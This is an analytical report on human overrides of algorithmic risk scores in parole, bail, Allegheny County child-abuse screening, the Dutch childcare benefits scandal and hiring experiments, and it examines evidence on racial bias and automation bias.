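In Assamidanov and Powell's study, officers chose a stricter level of supervision in 941 cases and a more lenient one in 1,254 (the paper's summary table reverses these two counts). After adjustment for people's records and other characteristics, a stricter override was associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower. A lenient override made no clear difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can safely ease supervision in some cases and spend the time saved on others.

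They argue that the benefit of stricter overrides is, if anything, understated, since officers pick people they think are dangerous. Their own figures cast doubt on this. The people officers moved up had more violent convictions, but they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for property and drug offences, which people tend to repeat, so some of them might have stayed out of trouble anyway. A benefit also doesn't prove that officers chose well, since closer supervision might have helped anyone who received it.

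The paper reports only raw racial shares and records everyone as Black or white. White people made up 43 percent of the cases in which officers agreed with the tool, but 35 percent of those in which they chose a stricter level. These shares imply that officers raised the level for about 13 percent of Black parolees and 9 percent of white ones, and lowered it equally often for both. The difference in violent convictions may explain part of the gap, but the study does not establish how much.

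### Private information or bias

Defenders of discretion say that judges override risk scores because they know things the scores leave out, while critics say that overrides let prejudice back into the decision. If judges have good additional information, their overrides should lower misconduct at a given release rate, and defendants who pose the same risk should be treated alike regardless of race. If judges act on prejudice, they sort defendants by something other than risk, so misconduct should rise and a racial gap should remain between defendants who pose the same risk.

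Angelova and colleagues provide the best evidence that private information can help judges. They trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts behind the score, then estimated how the judges would have done if they had always followed their usual pattern. The stronger judges beat the model of themselves, so they must have gained something from facts outside the score. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring the additional details in the report.

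Private information seems to do harm for most judges, but not every bad override is prejudiced. An out-of-state address, for example, can mislead a judge who gives no thought to race. Two results do point to race. After an unrelated violent arrest, judges' release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants, while the drop for white defendants was less than one point and indistinguishable from zero. In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the weaker group also gave more weight to race when deciding on cash bail. The survey is small, but the judges were describing their own reasons, and giving weight to race would be disparate treatment.

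Evidence of bias also comes from marginal defendants, the people judges only just decided to release. If judges applied one standard to everybody, these defendants would offend at the same rate regardless of race. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang estimated in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* that in Miami and Philadelphia, marginal white defendants were about 20 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants. Judges had therefore taken bigger risks on white defendants. The study covers bail decisions in general, so it is evidence of bias in overrides only if judges apply the same standards to them.

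Error and prejudice do not explain every override. Virginia's judges were deliberately lenient towards the young, which would count as error only if preventing crime were the sole purpose of a sentence. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when the political consequences of a mistake changed, although they had no new facts about defendants and their prejudices had not obviously changed. Improving overrides requires knowing what causes them, since better information will not help a judge who fears criticism in the press.

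Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm deciding bail by itself could cut jail populations by 42 percent with no rise in crime. Lacqueur and Copus (2022) calculate in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* that New York's parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without an increase in arrests, while removing racial disparities in release. Both simulations compare people with an algorithm that acts alone, which few courts or boards would accept.

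Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research from 2010 to 2025 and concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find the evidence comparing people with algorithms mixed. Experiments give both the same facts but leave out most of what a judge would see, while studies of real cases have to estimate outcomes nobody observed. They also note that a tool that predicts better than judges can still improve nothing if judges ignore it. The research is overwhelmingly American, and little of it examines when overrides help.

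A single court would struggle to fill that gap. Angelova and colleagues' method requires dozens of judges, near-random assignment of cases and a record of what released defendants did, and even then it could not reliably grade individual judges. Courts would need such grades before they could let only the most skilled judges override the score.

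## Child abuse call screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners' overrides of an algorithm appear to have narrowed a racial gap, whereas judges' overrides have sometimes widened such gaps. The screeners, who have much less power than judges, decide which reports of suspected child neglect lead to an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first predictive model of its kind in child protection.

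### From a call to an investigation

Teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and anonymous callers report families. State staff first pick out the reports that allege abuse as the law defines it, and the county must investigate all of these. The rest, about 85 percent of the total, mostly allege neglect, and the county investigates fewer than half of them.

For each of these calls, a screener reads the caller's allegations and looks the family up in a county database of past child protection cases, arrests, court records and use of public services. The screener then runs the tool, which estimates the risk that a court will remove each child in the home within two years and converts that risk into a score from 1 to 20. Race is not an input. The screener sees only the highest score in the household and proposes whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the proposal. The investigator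 who later visits the family does not see the score.

The tool also makes a recommendation at both ends of the scale. If the score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, it recommends an investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to close the report instead. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, it recommends closing the report, but the screener may investigate without approval.

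Before 2016, staff closed 27 percent of the highest-risk cases without an investigation and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, has argued that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year on very imperfect information, according to the NCJA, a criminal justice association.

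### The tool alone and the tool with screeners

To study what the screeners' discretion added, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues simulated a county in which the tool decided alone, in a 2022 paper. They used children from reports between August 2016 and May 2018 that the county was free to close. Their simulated rates match the shares of children labeled "high" risk, so in effect the rule was to investigate all of those children and only them. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Screeners using the tool investigated 62 and 53 percent, a gap of nine points.

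The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis, partly because the identification numbers they had relied on sometimes covered several children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the full analysis on 35,697 children, using a new dataset from the county.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap | Gap in original data |
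|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone, all "high" labels | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" labels only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points | 14.4 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9 points |

The main result held, but the comparison is less favourable to the screeners than it looks. The simulated tool investigates about 59 percent of these children, while the screeners investigated about 47 percent. A tool that investigated only the children with the highest scores, labelled "mandatory", would have a gap of 11.7 points. If the tool were limited to the screeners' number of investigations, its gap would probably be between 12 and 18 points. The simulation also uses scores that the county recalculated after fixing a fault, so the screeners did not always see those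 scores.

The narrower gap also does not show that screeners corrected for race. Under the override formula given earlier, overriding at the same rates for both groups shrinks any gap. If screeners had closed 37 percent of the reports that the simulated tool would have investigated and investigated 23 percent of the others, regardless of race, the result would be the observed rates of 50 and 43 percent. A screener who tossed a coin for every family would eliminate the gap entirely. Judging the overrides requires knowing whether screeners picked the right families to investigate.

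In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51 percent of children, compared with 46.5 percent for screeners using it. With the corrected data, the tool was correct for 48.4 percent and the screeners for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

### What screeners consider

Cheng and colleagues also interviewed the screeners, who said they judged a family's situation as a whole. The screeners did not accept the tool's definition of a correct decision, which depends on what happens to the child in the longer term. Stapleton and colleagues compare grading screeners on that measure to scoring someone at a game they are not playing.

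GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gives an example from a researcher who sat beside a screener. A relative had reported a young couple for using cocaine and leaving their one-year-old unsupervised in a filthy house. The couple's medical and criminal records showed past drug problems, which would tend to count against them in any score based on those records. But an earlier visit had found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and stayed at home with the child, and an employed father who admitted he was using again. The screener had to decide how much each fact mattered now. A model that accounts for past drug problems cannot easily tell whether a new report reflects a relapse or a relative's exaggeration.

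### When the score was wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that its database was returning zeros for some of the facts the model needed. This made some scores too high or too low, though most were right or nearly right. The county disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. If screeners had just followed the tool, they would have treated families with the same displayed score alike.

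Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of the families the tool had underrated and about 30 percent of the others. Among the families investigated, more than half of the underrated ones ended up with an open case, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified. Families who should have had a "mandatory" label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

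Screeners were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They did investigate families falsely labeled "mandatory" less often than all families with that label (57 percent against 66 percent). But at lower scores, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as correctly scored ones.

Screeners do seem to have used the tool. Among families whose true score called for a mandatory investigation, the investigation rate rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 percent. But screeners may not have noticed the fault. They could still see the correct records in the county's database and had heard the caller's story, so they may have judged the family mainly on those and used the score as one more piece of information.

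### An experiment in Colorado

The Allegheny studies all rely on past decisions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills report an experiment with a similar tool in a large, mostly white Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which of the latest reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly assigned families to two groups and let the teams see the tool's score for only one group. The study covered 4,681 children, whom the researchers followed through statewide hospital records.

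In the group with scores, hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower, at about 13 per 100 children compared with about 17 in the group without scores. This difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, while the difference in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment just meets it. Teams with scores chose differently among the families, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. The families they left alone turned out to be safer than those left alone by teams without scores.

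The tool seems to have helped by saving the teams the work of piecing together a family's history. It did not use the current allegation, so the teams had to assess that themselves. When they had a score, the teams more often mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family in their notes. Nearly all the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty or talked for at least 15 minutes.

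The evidence on race is much thinner, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Teams without the score investigated Black children with below-median risk far more often than other children at the same level of risk, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But some of these comparisons include as few as 23 children. The health gaps between advantaged and disadvantaged groups also shrank by half or more with the score, but the change could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported this reduction as highly significant, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software error.

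Children did slightly better when screening teams decided with the tool's help than they would have if the tool had decided alone, even under assumptions that favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families without further reducing harm to their children.

### The county's reply

When the Associated Press reported Cheng and colleagues' findings in April 2022, county officials called the research "hypothetical" and said that social workers could always override the tool, according to the Pulitzer Center. Their objection was reasonable, since the county never planned to let the tool decide alone. For families, the practical question is whether the tool made screeners' decisions better or worse. In the corrected data, the racial gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 points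 after it.

The county had commissioned its own evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert at Stanford. Published in 2019, it found that the tool had made screening more accurate and reduced the racial gap in opening cases. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) still raises many questions about how such tools work in practice, including whether pressure not to worsen racial disparities will make them less effective.

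*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, made a longer comparison, using nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. Before its launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. Afterwards the gap was about 3.3 points smaller, although part of the improvement disappeared over time. The gap narrowed most among reports with the highest scores, by 6.0 points, and that improvement lasted.

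Those are the reports for which a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override the tool. So it seems that screeners' discretion reduced the tool's racial gap, and that limiting this discretion reduced the gap in their own decisions. The two findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who used the tool with the tool acting alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with screeners who had no tool.

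### Fairer or safer?

A gap in investigations can narrow because an agency investigates fewer Black families or because it investigates more white ones. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against needless removals of children, accepted that the tool had reduced a racial gap but objected to how it did so. In the data for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. People who see an investigation mainly as an intrusion will see little good in the increase for white children. Those who see it as protection may welcome the increase, but they have reason to worry about the children whom screeners miss.

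Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as missed if the screener closed it and a child was taken into foster care within six months. The share of reports missed fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent for those involving only white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for those involving a Black child. On this measure, the tool made children of both races safer, but the gap between the two rates stayed at about 1.5 percentage points.

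Even this measure depends on decisions by the agency and the courts. If they remove Black children too readily, some of the "missed" Black children were never in serious danger, and a tool trained to predict removals will overestimate the risk in families like theirs. Hospital records, which the Colorado experiment used, are a better test because child protection staff do not create them.

Screeners see only the families that someone has reported. Black people make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. Even if screeners treated every report alike, Black families would face investigation at a much higher rate than white families.

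### The tool in 2026

Allegheny County still describes the tool as part of its screening. It has revised the model several times since 2016 and has advised other places considering similar tools. Illinois and Oregon have dropped their own tools.

The score is based partly on mental health and substance abuse records, which raises the question of whether it penalises parents with disabilities. The advocacy group Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026) says a federal inquiry into disability discrimination has been open since 2022 with no public findings. It also reports that the US government is offering child welfare agencies $6 million to pilot predictive analytics, including tools for use when a call comes in.

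### What the screeners had that others lack

Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account, which gave them recent information that the score did not fully reflect. They also had the records behind the score, so they still had the facts when the tool made an error, and they had time to read both. A Kentucky judge who hears a risk label over the phone and decides within minutes has much less basis for challenging the label.

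These screeners had also learned to make the decision before the tool existed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova ask whether staff hired later would do as well. They are also unsure whether explaining each score would have helped. Explanations might have exposed the fault sooner, or led the screeners to stop checking the records.

Needing a supervisor's approval probably made screeners think harder before closing a high-scoring report. But at ICE, supervisors overruled some of the officers who wanted to release people. A supervisor's effect depends on which decisions need approval and on what the supervisor wants.

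Screeners do not find out what happened to the families they sent for investigation or to those they left alone, so they can learn little from their overrides, good or bad.

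## Fraud checks in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. An algorithm picked some of the families for checks and rated applicants as riskier if they were not Dutch citizens. The officials who reviewed its selections had less information than Allegheny's screeners, because the system did not show them why it had picked a case. Officials also singled out families by nationality on their own initiative, and a harsh repayment rule turned small mistakes into large debts, neither of which a fairer algorithm would have prevented.

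### A benefit paid in advance

The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. About 583,000 households receive it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority's benefits division pays the money in advance, often before anyone has checked the application, and works out the correct amount later. Families may then have to repay some of it.

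Paying benefits before checking claims leaves room for fraud. In one notorious case, criminals brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pressing for tougher checks since 2011, and this case added to the pressure. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on a parliamentary inquiry, explains that the tax authority had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods. That gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were right.

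### What the risk model did

In 2013 the benefits division began using a self-learning model to choose which applications staff should check. The division trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new examples. The model compared each application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. The division said that staff checked, in principle, every application above 0.8, then the highest-scoring of the rest, but an employee said that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications from each monthly run.

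One indicator raised an applicant's score if they were not a Dutch citizen, though not by enough to trigger a check on its own. In a made-up example, two families send in applications that differ only in nationality. The Dutch family scores 0.78, and the system pays it automatically. Foreign nationality adds 0.05, so the other family scores 0.83 and staff check its application.

Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands legally. But the model did not measure legal residence, so a German registered with a Dutch municipality got a higher score than a Dutch citizen with the same right to the benefit. The regulator pointed out that the division could have used a more precise indicator of whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a municipality, or a holder of a valid residence permit. It concluded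 that the model discriminated by nationality without an objective justification.

The indicator probably reflected officials' earlier checks. The finance minister explained that the division had included it because of what past checks had found, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator's decision to fine the minister. If officials had checked foreigners more strictly, they would have recorded more errors among them. Foreigners may also have actually made more errors, for instance because some were less used to Dutch forms.

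The division removed the indicator in October 2018 for a statistical reason. When it retrained the model, citizenship no longer helped to predict errors.

### Reviewers who did not know why

A high score could delay a family's payment while a reviewer looked through the application, phoned the parents, wrote to ask for documents or invited them to an office. If everything was in order, the reviewer released the payment along with any arrears, so a mistaken flag was supposed to cause only a delay.

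Reviewers were not told why the model had flagged an application, which made flags harder to clear. A reviewer who knows that the model reacted to a long journey between home and nursery can ask about the journey and close the case. Without a reason, the reviewer has to search the whole application for anything that might be wrong, and is more likely to find a trivial error. According to Amnesty International, reviewers could label a parent a fraudster over any error, however minor.

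Parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. If the model had selected their case, even a sympathetic official could not have explained why.

Reviewers could, however, see the applicant's nationality in the file. One would expect selective adherence when an unexplained flag appears next to a foreign nationality, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the scandal as an example of it. Proof would require comparing how often reviewers cleared Dutch and foreign applicants who had the same score. The regulator investigated how the authority used nationality data but not how the reviews turned out, so selective adherence remains a plausible guess in this case.

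### Officials who searched by nationality

Officials also used nationality independently of the model. In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly count of benefit applications by nationality, to spot sudden rises. The division later deleted the results, citing privacy rules, and the regulator could not establish how long the counts continued. The regulator found one count only because an employee had kept a copy.

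When a tip came in about a childcare provider, officials pulled up the records of the parents who used it, including their nationality and any second nationality. They reasoned that people from the same background were more likely to be part of an organised fraud. The regulator found no evidence that nationality had ever been useful in a fraud investigation.

In two cases in 2014, officials retrieved the records of every childcare benefit applicant of one nationality in a given period. In the first, tax inspectors had found false deductions for gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. They suspected somebody was exploiting Ghanaians. The benefits division then retrieved the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. The regulator could not work out why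 a tip about so few people had led to a search of thousands. In their own summary, the officials found no clear link with nationality and suggested that the neighbourhood was a more likely explanation. In the second case, two identity numbers from an old fraud became active again, and officials retrieved the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants. They classed 246 of them as risky and decided to write to them.

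Officials, not an algorithm, chose these groups by searching a database for a nationality, much as Justin Fox searched humanities grants for the word "tribal". This was disparate treatment, even if the officials believed they were following up evidence of fraud. Amnesty International also reports that civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

When officials investigated a suspect provider, they occasionally looked up the model's scores for the parents linked to it, so the points for foreign nationality could count against parents in these investigations too.

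In January 2021 the government admitted that the authority had been more likely to investigate people with a foreign or dual nationality. The model's citizenship indicator cannot explain the extra checks on Dutch people with a second nationality, because it did not distinguish them from other Dutch citizens. The officials' searches, which covered second nationalities, are a more likely cause, though other indicators in the model may also have been related to people's backgrounds.

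The number of cases also suggests that the model did not select most of the victims. If staff received 100 applications a month, the model selected at most about 7,000 while it used the citizenship indicator. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

The regulator and Amnesty International disagree about whether this was racial discrimination. The regulator found discrimination by nationality, but not enough evidence that the authority had meant to distinguish by race or could have foreseen that effect. Amnesty calls the model racial profiling because, in its view, nationality is in practice part of ethnicity. The regulator's caution is reasonable for the citizenship indicator, which treated Canadians and Ghanaians alike, but harder to defend for the search of all Ghanaians.

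The regulator had received a tip about this in April 2017. That July the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. In April 2019 the head of the benefits division conceded that this statement was incorrect or incomplete. In January 2020 the division's system still contained the second nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens.

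### The repayment rule

The worst harm came after a check. If parents had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid their share of the costs late or incompletely, the authority could reclaim everything they had received and stop all future payments.

The rule hit poor families hardest, because they had received the most. The benefit covers up to 96 percent of childcare costs for low-income families and about a third for those with high incomes. Suppose two families each have childcare bills of €12,000 a year, and each pays €100 too little of its own contribution. The low-income family has received €11,520 and must repay all of it, while the high-income family must repay about €4,000.

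The authority added a second penalty without investigating the parents' intent. If it had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, it automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Some of these parents lost their homes or went bankrupt.

This rule did not mention nationality, and it would have ruined families however officials had identified them. Amnesty International says that families with an immigrant background were more often poor. If so, the rule still fell disproportionately on them, and it may count as disparate impact as well as cruelty. Officials had wide discretion over whom to suspect, but they had almost no freedom to excuse small mistakes.

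### The fine and the compensation

The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. In November 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model, and using it to look for organised fraud. The minister accepted the findings and said the extra checks on foreigners should never have happened.

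The compensation was much larger than the fine. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 who had come forward, a total of at least €570 million. Poor cooperation between agencies, changing political demands and a complicated procedure slowed the remaining payments, and some parents faced waiting years. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing for the discrimination.

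### An experiment with three teachers

The scandal broke while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were running experiments on selective adherence. Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board that could keep only two of three new teachers who had finished a trial period. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from one to ten that predicted future performance.

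The three teachers scored four, six and eight. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so anyone who dropped her was following the score over the assessment. The idea came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. Earlier experiments on court risk scores had instead compared people who saw an algorithm's advice with people who saw no advice, so they could not show whether people were responding to the algorithm or would have followed any expert's score.

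In the first experiment, with 605 Dutch adults in February 2020, 11.5 percent followed the algorithm's score and 11.9 percent followed the consultants' score. Around 80 percent instead dropped the teacher with the worst written assessment. In a second experiment a month later, with 904 adults, 10.8 percent followed the algorithm's score and 9.5 percent followed the consultants' score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

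Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no general automation bias. They suggest that pilots and doctors defer to machines because they have used reliable ones for years. If so, officials may become more deferential as they get used to algorithms. The task may also have made the score easy to resist, since the contrary evidence appeared beside it in a small table. A tax official facing an unexplained flag had to find such evidence themselves.

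### The teacher with a Moroccan name

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For about half the participants, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. For the rest, the teacher with the lowest score was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered the 792 participants of Dutch descent. The third experiment repeated the test with civil servants in February 2021. The table shows the share who dropped the teacher with the lowest score.

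| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| | Both | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| | Both | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name (12.3 percent) than when the teacher did not (8.6 percent). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected this bias to be worse with algorithmic advice than with human advice, but they found no significant difference. They conclude that replacing a human adviser with an algorithm does not remove the bias either.

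The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The gap is about 14 people, and it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The researchers had announced in advance that they would use such a test. Most of the gap came from participants who saw the consultants' scores, among whom it was 6.7 points, compared with one point among those who saw the algorithm's. The difference between those two gaps could also be due to chance, but the algorithm half of the experiment, taken alone, shows almost no selective adherence.

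The Moroccan name always went to the teacher with the lowest score, so the design could not distinguish participants who ignored the score and wanted to get rid of El Amrani from those who trusted the score more because of her name. Giving the name to a high-scoring teacher in some versions would have separated the two groups.

Two American experiments by Green and Chen, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review, give better evidence about algorithms in particular. Members of the public used a risk score to help predict whether defendants would reoffend. They followed the score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. The experiments did not include a human adviser for comparison, but testing whether people follow algorithms selectively does not require one.

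### Were the civil servants more alert?

The third experiment ran from 2 to 22 February 2021, a few weeks after the government resigned over the scandal. The 1,345 participants came from a panel of civil servants run by a government-owned research programme. They were less likely to follow the algorithm (4.8 percent) than the consultants (8.6 percent). They were also less likely to drop the teacher with the lowest score if she had a Moroccan name, the opposite of the previous year's result.

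Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and to the dangers of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. The 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm and the consultants about equally often (6.9 and 8.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance). The distrust was therefore concentrated among those who knew about such systems.

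This is fairly good evidence that the scandal made officials distrust algorithms. It is weaker evidence of why they favoured the teacher with the Moroccan name, because they did so even when the advice came from consultants. At least two other reasons could explain that preference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that training makes civil servants less prejudiced than the public, since many studies have found discrimination among trained officials. The result also counts against this explanation, because training in equal treatment should bring the gap close to zero, and these participants treated the teacher with the Moroccan name better than one with a Dutch name and the same evidence. They seem to have noticed the name and reacted to it.

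The more serious alternative explanation is that the civil servants gave the answer they thought looked good. A panel linked to the government asked them about a teacher called El Amrani just after a national scandal over discrimination. The survey was anonymous, but people may also want to see themselves as fair. Concern for appearances and real alertness to bias would produce the same survey answers. They would lead to different results only in real decisions, where officials have a backlog and nobody is obviously testing them for bias.

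Comparing the two experiments cannot separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of being a civil servant, because both the participants and the date changed. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also testing civil servants before the scandal or members of the public after it. The civil servants in the panel were also older, with an average age of 55, and more often male than the Dutch civil service as a whole.

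Alertness is still a reasonable explanation, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer it, though they accept that they do not know how long the effect lasts. An agency cannot rely on the effect if it depends on a recent scandal. Their later conference abstract, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describes a repeat of the experiment in which some participants, chosen at random, are made accountable for their choice before they decide. An agency could arrange such accountability itself. The abstract gives no results.

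## Experiments in hiring, lending and university admissions

Researchers have run experiments with people acting as recruiters, lenders and admissions officers. Unlike in studies of old court or tax records, the researchers control what the algorithm recommends, so they can show some reviewers biased advice, others fair advice and others none, then compare the decisions. The results differ widely. People recruited online for an American study mostly copied biased advice, European professionals followed advice of any kind only weakly, and admissions officers at an American university hardly reacted to changes in a score.

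### Choosing between two applicants

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to.

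The applicants were 528 real people from the same two countries. They had added up sets of four numbers for five minutes in a simulated work task. In a simulated loan, they had received a small sum that tripled in value, then decided how much of it to send back to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which lowered its accuracy from just over 91 percent to just under 85 percent. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

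Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant on every characteristic, from a double minus to a double plus, and gave an overall grade. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done, but only a few euros were at stake.

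Before making any choices, the professionals also rated each characteristic from irrelevant to highly important and said which type of applicant they favoured. The researchers multiplied the importance (0 to 3) by the direction of the preference, so someone who cared a great deal about hiring men got the maximum score in that direction. Participants rated interview, income and education as most important and gender as least important, but 51 percent said they preferred men and 60 percent preferred Germans. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones. The measure depends on people admitting to such preferences. Participants also saw a table of their own answers before choosing, which may have encouraged them to act on those answers.

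The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI equally often, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the overall grades were two steps apart, such as a plus against a minus, they picked the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. However, the models' advice was probably better than a real employer could expect, because the researchers had trained the models on the same 528 applicants.

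Although the AI's influence was weak, it still changed the overall choices. Without AI, choices favoured women, although about half the professionals had said they preferred men. This gender bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI, so the warning about discrimination evidently did not fully protect people from the AI's bias. Bias by nationality persisted with the fair AI, and the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI may have removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias because professionals had rated nationality as more important than gender and were less willing to set it aside.

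Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This could be the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for among Dutch citizens and civil servants. But stated preferences affected choices by about the same amount in all three groups, so the data also fit a simpler explanation, that the AI influenced people equally whatever their preferences. For example, suppose that, when choosing between a man and a woman without AI, one lender picks the man 55 percent of the time and another 45 percent. If an AI that recommends the man raises both figures by five points, the first lender agrees with it in 60 percent of cases and the second in 50 percent, even though the advice influenced them equally.

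The same result also reduces the concern that a prejudiced reviewer could use neutral advice as a baseline for discriminating more precisely. The fair AI neither strengthened nor removed people's preferences, so a fair model can still lead to unfair decisions.

### Company interests and missing guidance

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held small workshops with them. These professionals said they represented their employer's point of view, and they were reluctant to challenge company guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025), warns that reviewers may therefore go along with a biased AI when its bias suits the organisation.

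Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the profession. Participants in the experiment had no employer to please, so company loyalty cannot directly explain their choices. But the interviews suggest that pressure to please an employer, which the experiment left out, does matter, and ICE officers seem to have felt something similar when management removed the release recommendation.

The volunteers also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They were happy to use one to analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least willing to trust it with impressions such as how an interview had gone. They thought they were better than the AI at judging individual cases, but complained that they rarely learned whether their own decisions or the AI's had turned out well, a problem they share with Allegheny's call screeners.

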